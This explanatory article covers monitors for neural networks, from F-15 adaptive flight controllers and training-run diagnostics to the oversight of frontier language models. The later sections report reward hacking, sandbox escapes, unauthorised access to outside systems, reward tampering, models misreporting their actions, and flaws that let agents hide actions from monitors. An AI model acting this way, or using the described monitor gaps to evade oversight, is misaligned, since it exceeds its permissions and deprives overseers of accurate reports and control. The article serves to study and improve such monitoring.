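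Suppose one monitor reads 0.2 and the other three read 0. A rule for four good readings might give very high confidence, and a rule for one normal and three good readings might give high confidence. In the usual form of this method, a rule applies only as strongly as its weakest condition, so the two rules apply with strengths of 0.6 and 0.4. The system then merges their conclusions into a single number, somewhere between high and very high.

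The thesis compares several ways of doing these calculations. Categories with straight edges made the confidence jump and kept it too low even when the readings were close to 0, so Mladenovski replaced them with smooth curves. Calculating the final number from only the conclusions with the strongest support made the confidence oscillate after a failure. Taking the centre of area of all the conclusions worked better.

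The system can also display the confidence level as a traffic light instead of a final number. Green means very high confidence, yellow medium and red very low. Yellow and green together show a level between medium and very high, and yellow and red together show one between medium and very low. In 2006, Cukic and colleagues were still adjusting the fuzzy rules and working on such a signal to warn pilots or engineers. The colours are easier to read than two curves, but they hide disagreement between the monitors because the fuzzy system produces only one result.

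### The nine simulated cases

Mladenovski tested both methods on nine runs from the F-15 simulator. Each run had 800 frames at 20 frames a second, and seven of the runs had a failure at frame 600. The DCS network trained only on frames 500 to 700, one frame at a time. In those seven runs, it therefore had five seconds of normal data before the failure and five seconds of data after it.

| Case | Failure | Confidence by Murphy's rule | Fuzzy confidence |
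| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Left stabilator locked at 0° | Both values fall and the gap widens | Similar fall |
| 2 | Left stabilator locked at +3° | Both values fall sharply and recover after about 60 frames | Falls very low and recovers after about 60 frames |
| 3 | Left stabilator locked at −3° | Falls to about 0.7, with a gap of about 0.2 | Falls to about 0.7 |
| 4 | Right aileron locked at +3° | Lower value about 0.7, upper about 0.9 | Falls only slightly |
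| 5 | Right aileron locked at −3° | Lower value 0.8, upper 0.9, for about 10 frames | Similar fall |
| 6 | Half of left stabilator lost | Falls below 0.4, with a gap of up to 0.4, for about 60 frames | Falls significantly for about 60 frames |
| 7 | Half of right aileron lost | Falls slightly for a short time | Falls slightly for a short time |
| 8 and 9 | None | Stays high, with a very small gap | Stays high |

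The confidence fell in all seven failure runs and stayed high in both normal runs, as a useful measure should. The fall was large for some stabilator failures and small for the aileron failures. The two methods differed most in case 4, where only the distance to the nearest node rose strongly. The highest reading has half the weight in the lower value from Murphy's rule, so that value fell to about 0.7, while the fuzzy confidence hardly changed. This supports showing the lower value as well as any average.

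No reading in case 7 exceeded 0.2. With n = 0.5, the combined belief in E cannot exceed the largest reading, so the confidence cannot have fallen below 0.8. An alarm threshold of 0.75 on the lower confidence value would therefore miss cases 5 and 7. A higher threshold might catch them, but the nine runs contain less than a minute of normal flight in the monitored period, too little to estimate how often that threshold would raise false alarms.

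The confidence measure can respond weakly even when the method is working, because it measures confidence in the network rather than damage to the aircraft. A network that needs only a small correction may learn it almost at once. Mladenovski interprets the brief fall in case 5 this way, as a sign that the controller could ignore the network for half a second. Confirming this would require comparing the network's corrections with the correct ones in each frame, which the case studies do not do.

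### Two accounts of the damaged aileron

Case 7 conflicts with the earlier workshop paper by Liu and colleagues. In that paper, the distances took longer to recover from the loss of half the right aileron than from a stabilator locked at +3 degrees. In Mladenovski's runs, the same stabilator failure produced the stronger and longer response.

The scaling may explain part of the conflict, because Liu and colleagues plotted the raw distances, whereas Mladenovski divided them by their running maximum. If a distance reached 7.5 when the network began to learn and rises to 1.5 after the failure, the raw curve has an obvious spike, but the scaled reading is only 0.2. A slow recovery from 0.2 would also be hard to see, because it changes the confidence so little.

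The two simulations may also have used different networks, flight conditions or manoeuvres. Liu and colleagues used only one of the five DCS networks, and Mladenovski does not name the network behind the nine cases. Manoeuvres matter because damage to an aileron has little effect on the aircraft's response until the controller moves that aileron, so a run with little rolling would produce a weak signal. Mladenovski does not compare the two results, and together they do not show which kind of failure disturbs the network more.

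### Problems with the confidence measure

Because the scale depends on a running maximum, the same distance can produce different readings at different times. After a severe failure sets a new maximum, a later, less severe failure produces a low reading, even though the already damaged aircraft has less margin for error. Every run also starts with readings of 1, because each monitor's first value is its own maximum. An engineer could avoid both problems by taking a fixed scale from a large set of normal flights, but would then need a new scale whenever the weighting of the inputs changed.

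When a monitor sets a new record, its belief of exactly 1 would decide the result regardless of the other monitors, so Mladenovski replaces it with a number slightly below 1. If one monitor sets a record while the other three read 0.05, the lower confidence value is 0.30 with a substitute of 0.99 and 0.12 with 0.999. How far confidence falls at a failure can therefore depend more on the substitute than on the failure.

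Mladenovski did not test other values of n. The thesis proposes measuring the correlations between the monitors, grouping closely correlated ones, choosing a value of n for each group, and then combining the groups with n = 0.5 because they are independent. The last step contradicts the thesis's own explanation of the rule, in which n should be close to 1 for independent sources.

The thesis also leaves the alarm threshold to the designer of each system. Mladenovski claims that the two methods surpass the state of the art, but the case studies compare them only with each other. Cukic and colleagues more cautiously describe the simulator results as "heuristic evidence". *Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems* (Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) later applied Murphy's rule to data from an actual adaptive flight control system and reported that the monitors detected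 diverging learning. This supports using the measure as a sign of instability, but it does not establish that a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to any particular chance that the network is right.

### How recent systems combine monitors

Several systems from 2026 combine alarms instead of beliefs. Each monitor keeps its own scale and threshold, and a simple rule combines their alarms into an overall one. An OR rule raises the overall alarm if any monitor raises its own, while an AND rule requires all of them to do so. This avoids converting unlike measurements to a common scale, but it treats a value just above a threshold the same as an extreme one.

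Dario and colleagues connect their runway monitors in series, which amounts to an OR rule. They first check the aircraft's position and attitude, using the kind of data that GPS and inertial sensors provide. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and have a roll angle of no more than 10 degrees. This check comes before the input and activation monitors because it does not require running the network. It cannot detect fog or a faulty camera, which leave the position data unchanged, so the input monitor has to detect them from the image.

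False alarms accumulate when monitors are used in series. If three monitors each raise an alarm independently on 5% of acceptable images, the series stops 14% of those images. Dario and colleagues therefore measure how often their monitors interrupt a network that was working correctly, as well as how much danger they remove and how much remains.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) is about combining different kinds of monitor for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by using software tools. In its main experiment, two monitors with different inputs and different kinds of verdict control the same sequence of actions. The test has 6 unsafe requests and 28 safe ones, and follows fixed scripts without a language model. It can therefore show whether the software enforces the monitors' verdicts correctly, but not how well the monitors would judge a real agent's behaviour.

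*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, combining monitors with OR when they miss different failures and with AND when they raise false alarms on different cases. The paper tests this on a language model that has to identify one of two names in a sentence. One monitor uses features of the model's internal activations, and the other is a hand-written rule about which name appears twice. The internal monitor's false alarm rate doubled each time the type of sentence changed, while the AND combination detected every target case without any false alarms. But an AND combination can only detect what both monitors detect, so the hand-written rule must also have detected every case. It also raised no false alarms, so the internal monitor added nothing in this test. The paper notes that the hand-written rule had been tuned to the sentence forms in the test and would fail on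 entirely unexpected ones.

*ReAP* (2026) provides a more informative comparison, with two monitors for neural networks that control robots. A detector recognises failures visible in the camera image, and a predictor estimates from the robot's intended actions whether a failure is coming. The experiment tested two robot models. OpenVLA failed in 75 of 150 attempts at tasks, and π0 failed in 60 of 150. The table gives results for a single random seed, with the rates for each monitor alone calculated from the paper's counts.

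| Robot model | Alarm rule | Failures detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | Predictor alone | 58 of 75 (77%) | 13 of 75 (17%) |
| OpenVLA | Detector alone | 45 of 75 (60%) | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| OpenVLA | OR | 62 of 75 (83%) | 21 of 75 (28%) |
| OpenVLA | AND | 41 of 75 (55%) | 6 of 75 (8%) |
| π0 | Predictor alone | 42 of 60 (70%) | 2 of 90 (2%) |
| π0 | Detector alone | 47 of 60 (78%) | 2 of 90 (2%) |
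| π0 | OR | 51 of 60 (85%) | 3 of 90 (3%) |
| π0 | AND | 38 of 60 (63%) | 1 of 90 (1%) |

The OR rule detected the most failures with both robot models, but its advantage over the better single monitor was small. On OpenVLA, adding the detector to the predictor caught 4 more failures and caused 8 more false alarms. Lowering the predictor's threshold might have achieved as much. On π0, adding the predictor to the detector also caught 4 more failures but caused only 1 more false alarm. The predictor was the better monitor on OpenVLA and the detector was better on π0, so a designer who did not know in advance which would work better had a good reason to use both.

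The monitors' misses are also correlated. If they were independent, both monitors would have missed about 7 of OpenVLA's 75 failures and about 4 of π0's 60, but they both missed 13 and 9, respectively. Some failures are apparently hard for both monitors to detect, so a calculation that assumed independence would underestimate how many get past both.

An OR or AND rule also discards information about which monitor raised the alarm. When both monitors raised an alarm on OpenVLA, 41 of 47 attempts failed (87%). When only the predictor did, 17 of 24 failed (71%), and when only the detector did, 4 of 12 failed (33%). When neither did, 13 of 67 failed (19%). A confidence measure could report how often the robot had failed after the same pattern of alarms. The smaller groups contain too few attempts for precise figures. The failure rates would also change with the robot and its tasks, so a designer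 would have to measure them again for each new use.

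## Monitoring the training of networks that are fixed before use

The centreline network, like most neural networks in use, is a fixed network, so it learns only on its developer's computers, unlike the F-15 network, which had to learn while a pilot depended on it. No aircraft is at risk during training, so if something goes wrong the developer has time to investigate and can stop the run, roll it back or decline to deploy the result. A rollback needs a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that the training program saves at intervals. With a checkpoint every six hours and a monitor that detects a fault two hours after it begins, the developer loses at most eight hours of training. False alarms also do less harm than in flight, because they only take up an engineer's time and leave some computers idle, so the developer can set a low alarm threshold.

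Language models that use software tools during training are an exception, because their actions can reach other people's computers before training ends. That risk led the developers OpenAI and Anthropic to pause parts of these models' training in 2026.

### What the numbers in a training run reveal

Training programs measure error with a loss, a number that is small when the network's answers are close to the correct ones. Its starting value is often predictable. For example, an untrained network that sorts images into ten classes should give each class a probability of about 0.1. The usual loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so it should start near −ln 0.1 = 2.3. If it starts at 9 instead, that suggests badly chosen initial weights or a mistake in the loss calculation.

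*Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) introduced TheDeepChecker, a debugging program that automates checks of this kind. According to *torchtest2* (2026), TheDeepChecker examines the data, the initial weights and the initial loss before training starts. It then tests whether the network can fit a single small batch of examples. A working network can memorise a batch that small, so a failure probably means that the training program contains a bug. TheDeepChecker monitors the training itself only after these two phases.

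Once training is under way, the shape of the loss curve matters more than any single value. Take a network with one weight w, whose best value is 0, and a loss of w²/2. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, which here is simply w. Each update subtracts the gradient multiplied by a step size η, called the learning rate:

w_new = w − ηw = (1 − η)w.

With η = 0.5, the weight halves at every step. With η = 0.001, the loss falls by only 0.2% per step, and the curve looks almost flat. With η = 2.5, each update overshoots so far that the weight becomes −1.5 times its previous value. The loss grows by a factor of 2.25 per step, and training diverges.

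A flat loss curve can also come from gradients that are too small, so an engineer needs to check the gradients. In a real network the gradient is a list with one number per weight, and its norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a gradient of (3, 4) has a norm of 5. The program calculates the gradient backwards from the output, and each layer multiplies it by some factor. If ten layers each multiply it by 1/4, the first layer receives about a millionth of the original. The early layers then barely learn, which is called a vanishing gradient. If each layer multiplies it by 4, the first layer receives about a million times the original, and one update can ruin the weights. A flat loss curve with normal norms in every layer suggests a low learning rate instead.

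A simple monitor for exploding gradients compares each norm g with a running average m of the earlier ones. It raises an alarm at step t if

g_t > k · m_{t−1}, where m_t = βm_{t−1} + (1 − β)g_t.

The constant k is the multiple that triggers the alarm, and β sets how slowly the average changes. The table shows an invented run with k = 3, β = 0.9 and a starting average of 2.

| Step | Gradient norm | Average before the step | Limit | Alarm |
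| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.00 | 6.00 | No |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.02 | 6.06 | No |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.01 | 6.02 | No |
| 4 | 9.0 | 2.05 | 6.14 | Yes |
| 5 | 8.0 | 2.74 | 8.23 | No |

The monitor flags the jump at step 4 but misses the almost equally large norm at step 5, because the jump has already raised the average. Leaving flagged steps out of the average solves this. Slow growth is harder to detect. If the norm rises by 5% at every step, its ratio to the running average settles at 1.5 and never triggers the alarm, although after 100 steps the norm is about 130 times its original size. The Lyapunov-like monitors on the F-15 have the same weakness with gradual failures. A second, fixed limit on the norm can catch this kind of growth.

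Monitoring activations can reveal dead units, a fault that the overall loss can hide. Suppose a node outputs max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with weights of 2 and 1 and inputs between 0 and 1. Its weighted sum is at most 3, so if a bad update pushes its bias b to −4, the node outputs 0 for every input. Its gradient is then also 0, so training can no longer change its weights, and the unit is dead. A monitor can count the nodes that output 0 for a whole batch of examples. It should repeat the count over several batches, since a healthy node that responds to snow will also output 0 on a batch of summer images.

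Invalid values are the easiest fault to recognise if the program checks for them. Many training programs use 16-bit numbers to save memory, and in their most common format these cannot exceed 65,504. Calculating e¹², about 162,755, therefore gives infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives a value that means "not a number". If that value reaches the loss, the next update can spread it to every weight. A monitor needs a separate check for invalid values because the gradient rule above would not raise an alarm for "not a number", since any greater-than comparison with it is false in standard computer arithmetic.

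Faults in the data are harder to see because the calculation runs correctly. Suppose that a tenth of the runway images come from a recording whose labels swap left and right, and that the network cannot tell which images these are. To minimise the squared error, it learns to output the average label, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the true distance. For an aircraft 2 m from the centreline, it would estimate 1.6 m. The loss curve would fall and level off as usual, but at a higher value than with correct labels. Plotting the loss separately for each recording would expose the fault, because the errors on the mislabelled recording would be nine times as large as those on the others.

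### Programs that check a run automatically

It is hard for an engineer to watch all these curves, so researchers wrote programs that apply the rules automatically. *TFCheck* (2019) presented an early one for TensorFlow, a widely used software library for neural networks. When TFCheck finds an issue, it logs a warning or stops the run, depending on its settings. Its evaluation used only 15 faulty programs, 4 of which the researchers wrote themselves to imitate known issues.

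AUTOTRAINER, which Zhang, Zhai, Ma and Shen published in 2021, added automatic repair. *Repairing DNN Architecture* (2023) describes how it works. The program takes a saved network and its training settings, starts training, and records accuracy, loss and gradients. It applies fixed rules to detect vanishing gradients, exploding gradients, dead units, an oscillating loss and slow convergence. When it detects a problem, it tries its built-in repairs in a set order until the problem disappears, and reports failure if none works. Each repair continues training from the existing network instead of restarting, which saves time but keeps the changes that the faulty training made to the weights.

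According to *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024), AUTOTRAINER repaired 309 (98%) of the 316 faults it found in 262 programs. This repair rate doesn't count the faults that AUTOTRAINER missed. *DeepDiagnosis* (2021) reports that the repairs raised accuracy by 47.08% on average. Such a large gain is plausible because a network with dead units or vanishing gradients may have learned very little before the repair. The DeepDiagnosis tool covers eight symptoms and focuses on locating the cause of a problem. Deep4Deep, a later tool, outperformed both at finding and locating faults, according to its developers' own comparison.

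All these tools rely on symptoms that someone listed in advance, and they work best when a fault disturbs the loss or the gradients. Some faults disturb neither, and engineers call these silent errors. For example, a bug in the software that coordinates the many processors used to train a large network can leave the network slightly wrong while the loss falls normally. Engineers may discover such an error only after weeks of expensive training.

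TrainCheck, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, checks training software for silent errors. According to *torchtest2*, it first records the function calls and the values of variables in training programs that are known to work. From these records it infers invariants, which are statements that held throughout the correct runs, and then checks whether a new run satisfies them. For example, one invariant might be that two processors' copies of the same weight are always equal. If one copy is 0.731 after an update and the other is 0.729, the invariant fails immediately, although the difference is far too small to notice in the loss.

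TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors, each within one iteration of the training loop. Most of the 20 came from distributed training, compilers and software frameworks, where tools that track symptoms have little to observe. Because the sample is small, the result is consistent with a detection rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%, even if the 20 errors were a random selection of all silent errors. If the reference runs contain an error, TrainCheck may learn it as normal behaviour. A correct run may also violate an invariant learned from those runs if a developer has since deliberately changed the training method.

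### Testing checkpoints

A network can behave badly even if its training run had no numerical faults, so developers of language models also test the model's behaviour during training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that developers' policies typically schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. One reason to test before training ends is that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the model.

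The basic method is to run the same test suite on successive checkpoints and look for changes. Suppose one checkpoint deceives the user in 8 of 200 test conversations and the next in 14. The rate has risen from 4% to 7%, but a difference of this size can easily arise by chance with so few conversations. With 2,000 conversations and the same rates, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Detecting rare behaviour requires even larger suites. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a suite of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of showing it even once.

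In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further training, to keep the expensive early part of the work.

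Test suites mostly find the kinds of failure that their designers thought of. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and the company wrote in a later assessment that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a faulty setup and no permitted solution, which tests whether the model stops or goes beyond its limits.

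### Directions that track character traits

A test suite covers only what a model writes or does on the chosen prompts. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, make it possible to look for a change of character in the activations as well. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. From this description, an automatic procedure produces two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without it. The persona vector is the mean of the first group minus the mean of the second.

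An invented example with two activations shows how to use such a vector for monitoring. Suppose the mean activations are (2.0, 1.5) when a model flatters the user and (0.5, −0.5) when it does not. The difference is (1.5, 2.0), and dividing it by its length, 2.5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To score a checkpoint, the monitor takes its mean activations on ordinary prompts, multiplies the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, and adds the results.

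| Source of the activations | Mean activations | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses without flattery | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.1 |
| Earlier checkpoint | (0.6, −0.4) | 0.04 |
| Later checkpoint | (1.2, 0.6) | 1.2 |
| Responses with flattery | (2.0, 1.5) | 2.4 |

The later checkpoint has moved about halfway towards the flattering responses. A developer could set a threshold at, say, 0.5 and examine any checkpoint that exceeds it. Subtracting a multiple of the same vector from the activations while the model runs suppresses the trait, and the textbook suggests this as a possible remedy for unwanted changes from further training.

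The score is useful only if it rises and falls with the model's behaviour, and a developer has to check this by reading or grading responses from several checkpoints. The weights also change during training, so a direction that matched flattery in an early checkpoint may match it less well in a later one. Someone also has to name a trait before it can be monitored. Later researchers covered a broader range with ten vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions in a standard psychological model of personality, but none of these is specific to attacking other computers to pass a test.

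### Checking for reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program called a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. For instance, a model asked to write a sorting program might find the three lists the grader uses as tests and write code that prints the three correct answers.

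The reward curve cannot reveal this because it rises whether the model learns to sort or to cheat. Similarly, the measured error of the centreline network that learned a GPS offset fell while its estimates got worse. A monitor needs information that the grader doesn't use, such as the results of running the model's programs on hidden tests. If the pass rates on visible and hidden tests are 85% and 80% early in training but 95% and 60% later, the widening gap suggests reward hacking. Other checks search the model's transcripts for known tricks, or examine the training environments (the tasks, tools and graders) for loopholes.

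Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such checks in unusual detail. Anthropic began building its monitoring tools with Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to hack rewards it had noticed only late in training. In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, staff saw the model write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic rolled back three days of training to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits. It also changed the training environments, because the model would probably have learned the same habits again in the original ones.

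By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults including loopholes, broken tasks and wrong settings. It returned the flagged environments to use only after repairs. Automated monitors had already flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the alarms as false, so a better detection rate would not have helped in those cases.

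To test what could happen without this filtering, Anthropic also trained a large model on 80 real environments that were open to reward hacking. It then placed the model in simulated cybersecurity incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other computers, and attacked simulated systems outside. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

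The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is good evidence that the extra training caused the change. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training runs, in which loopholes affect a much smaller share of the environments. Anthropic suspects that its remaining faulty environments contributed to the real incidents of that summer, but it had not finished its investigation and does not consider cheating in training the only cause.

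Training a model against a monitor's score can make the monitor less informative. This matters especially for the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts, because developers also use it to monitor models in service. Anthropic found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought, traced this to several wrong settings and added technical barriers to prevent it. OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see the chain of thought, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports.

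### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that the company expanded during the pause. Small classifiers inspect the model's activations for every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. This keeps costs down because the investigators examine only a small part of the activity, but they never examine cases that the classifiers miss. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity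 it covers.

The reaction was slow by the standards of a flight controller. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flagged a concern. For the most serious alerts, its teams then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. An hour's delay in responding to a numerical fault would only waste computation, but it could be far too long if a model is attacking another system.

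Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the same summer. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company told Axios the pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Anthropic resumed most of the training with a new classifier that monitors for escape attempts, which it adapted so that training would not reward the model for evading the classifier. At the end of August, some environments were still paused, awaiting manual review or an updated classifier.

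OpenAI paused training again after an incident on 20 September. A research model in training exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, OpenAI says in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

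OpenAI also says that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort. In a review earlier that year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research discovered a serious flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

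### Safety cases before training continues

While the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). The eventual goal is a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which is a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that AI models are hard to analyse as rigorously as systems in those industries.

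The guidelines would make continuing a training run conditional on the results of several monitors. For example, developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and set a level at which the run may not proceed. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the rules for alarms and approval. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The automatic pause removes one weakness of the August procedure, which depended on people to act. Before a run, a member of another team looks for gaps in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run.

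A pause doesn't undo a faulty model's effects on other models. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that developers should therefore be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models' answers. Suppose a developer rolls back a model with a hidden preference for flattery after it has graded a million of its successor's answers. The successor may learn the same preference from the grades, even though its own training shows no fault.

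These rules depend mainly on OpenAI's own judgment, because its staff write the safety case and its senior managers hold the vetoes, though its guidelines call for auditors to have enough access to check the case. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves from there to the public. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and evaluates during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. IT之家 adds that a new control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. Most of the delay in stopping a model would then come from noticing the problem and deciding to act.

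On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported, citing TechCrunch, that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

The same article describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders for shared capability limits, which developers could exceed only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. They suggest criteria for the first limit that focus on whether people can still monitor the models, since OpenAI finds that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow. They propose measuring capability with perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4 and a loss of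 1.9 gives about 6.7. Developers could therefore also use the loss curve as a sign that a model is becoming too capable for its safeguards. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code.

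## Checking inputs and internal activations against the training data

A fixed network no longer learns once it is in service, so there is no loss curve to monitor. A monitor can still compare each new case with the training data, using either the input itself or the activations it produces inside the network. If the new case resembles the training data, the developer has some reason to expect the network to perform as well as it did in tests.

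### Novelty detection in the 1990s

In the early 1990s, industrial users of neural networks struggled to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural-Network Validation*, identified novel inputs as an important source of errors and studied how the reliability of a network's outputs depends on how novel its inputs are. Bishop's test case was monitoring oil flow in multiphase pipelines, which carry oil together with gas or water.

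Novel inputs are risky because training reduces the error only on the training examples. Suppose a network learns from pipelines in which oil makes up 20% to 60% of the flow. At 90% oil, the network could output almost anything without raising its training error, so training gives no reason to expect a good answer.

Bishop measured novelty by statistical likelihood, meaning how densely the training data lie around the new input. One way to estimate this is to centre a small bell curve on every training point and average the heights of the curves at the new input. With training points at 1, 2 and 3, and curves of height exp(−d²) at distance d, an input of 2 scores 0.58 and an input of 5 scores 0.006. A monitor with a threshold of 0.05 would flag the input of 5. The calculation needs one term for every training point, which makes it slow for large training sets.

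### The smallest sphere around normal flight

Liu and colleagues built their novelty detector for the F-15 controller with Support Vector Data Description (SVDD), a method Tax and Duin published in 1999. SVDD needs only examples of normal data, which engineers can record in large amounts before any failure occurs.

In its basic form, SVDD finds the smallest sphere that contains all the normal data points x₁, x₂ and so on. It looks for the centre a and the radius R that

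minimise R², subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² for every point xᵢ.

The centre is a weighted average of the data, a = Σ αᵢxᵢ, with non-negative weights αᵢ that sum to 1. Most of the weights are zero because points inside the sphere don't affect its size. Only points on the boundary have positive weights. The monitor accepts a new point z if its distance from the centre is at most the radius R, or ‖z − a‖² ≤ R².

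A plain sphere fits badly when the normal data form a crescent or two separate groups, because it also encloses the empty space between them. Liu and colleagues therefore measured similarity with the Gaussian kernel,

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / s²),

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The method still draws a sphere, but in a transformed space, and in the original space the boundary can bend around the data. The acceptance test becomes

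1 − 2 Σᵢ αᵢK(z, xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ R².

The left side is again the squared distance from the centre. It is small when z is close to the points with positive weights.

The width s has a large effect. In a made-up example, the normal data are two points, at 0 and 2, so each has a weight of ½.

| Kernel width | R² | Squared distance of a point at 1 | Squared distance of a point at 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
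| s = 1 | 0.49 | 0.77 (rejected) | 1.14 (rejected) |
| s = 3 | 0.18 | 0.03 (accepted) | 0.56 (rejected) |

With the narrow kernel, the monitor accepts almost nothing except the two recorded points and would raise many false alarms. With the wide kernel, it also accepts points between them. An engineer can also relax the test by accepting points slightly beyond the radius. Liu and colleagues warn that this makes the boundary rougher and that the monitor then detects fewer abnormal points, so the tolerance needs testing for each application.

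They fitted the description to 800 data points from 40 seconds of normal simulated flight, then applied it to the runs with the locked stabilator and the half-missing aileron. In both runs, the novelty score peaked after the failure at frame 100. Three of the seven numbers in each data point are derivative errors, so the detector can respond to a change in the aircraft's behaviour even at a familiar speed and height.

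Liu and colleagues call the detector "reasonably effective and accurate", but they show only plots of two runs and give no detection rate or false alarm rate. The 40 seconds of normal flight cover only a small part of what an undamaged F-15 does, so one flying at an altitude missing from those 800 points could also fall outside the boundary.

### Passing disturbances and lasting failures

The DCS network must learn from the novel data that follow a failure, so a detector should not keep all novel data away from it. But a gust or a brief sensor fault also produces novel data, and the network should not learn from those. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* separates the two cases by how long the novelty lasts and how great it is.

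As a hypothetical example, a detector could add the amount by which the novelty score exceeds its threshold in each frame to a running total, reset the total to zero after a normal frame, and pass data to the network once the total reaches 3. If a severe failure raises the score 1.5 above the threshold, its data reach the network after two frames, or a tenth of a second. A mild failure that raises the score 0.3 above the threshold takes ten frames. Data from a sensor fault that raises it 1 above the threshold for a single frame never reach the network. Data from a mild gust that lasts a full second do, because nothing distinguishes the gust from a mild failure in that time.

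Any such rule delays learning, and during the delay the controller uses derivatives for an undamaged aircraft. The paper notes that it may take time to tell whether a disturbance is temporary, yet the system must respond to extreme changes as quickly as possible. It reports that in the F-15 study the detector effectively filtered out temporary disturbances and detected failures.

If the description of normal flight stays the same, a damaged aircraft counts as novel for the rest of the flight, even after the network has learned to compensate. The novelty score therefore cannot show whether the network's output has become trustworthy again, and the pilot would need the stability monitors or another check on the output.

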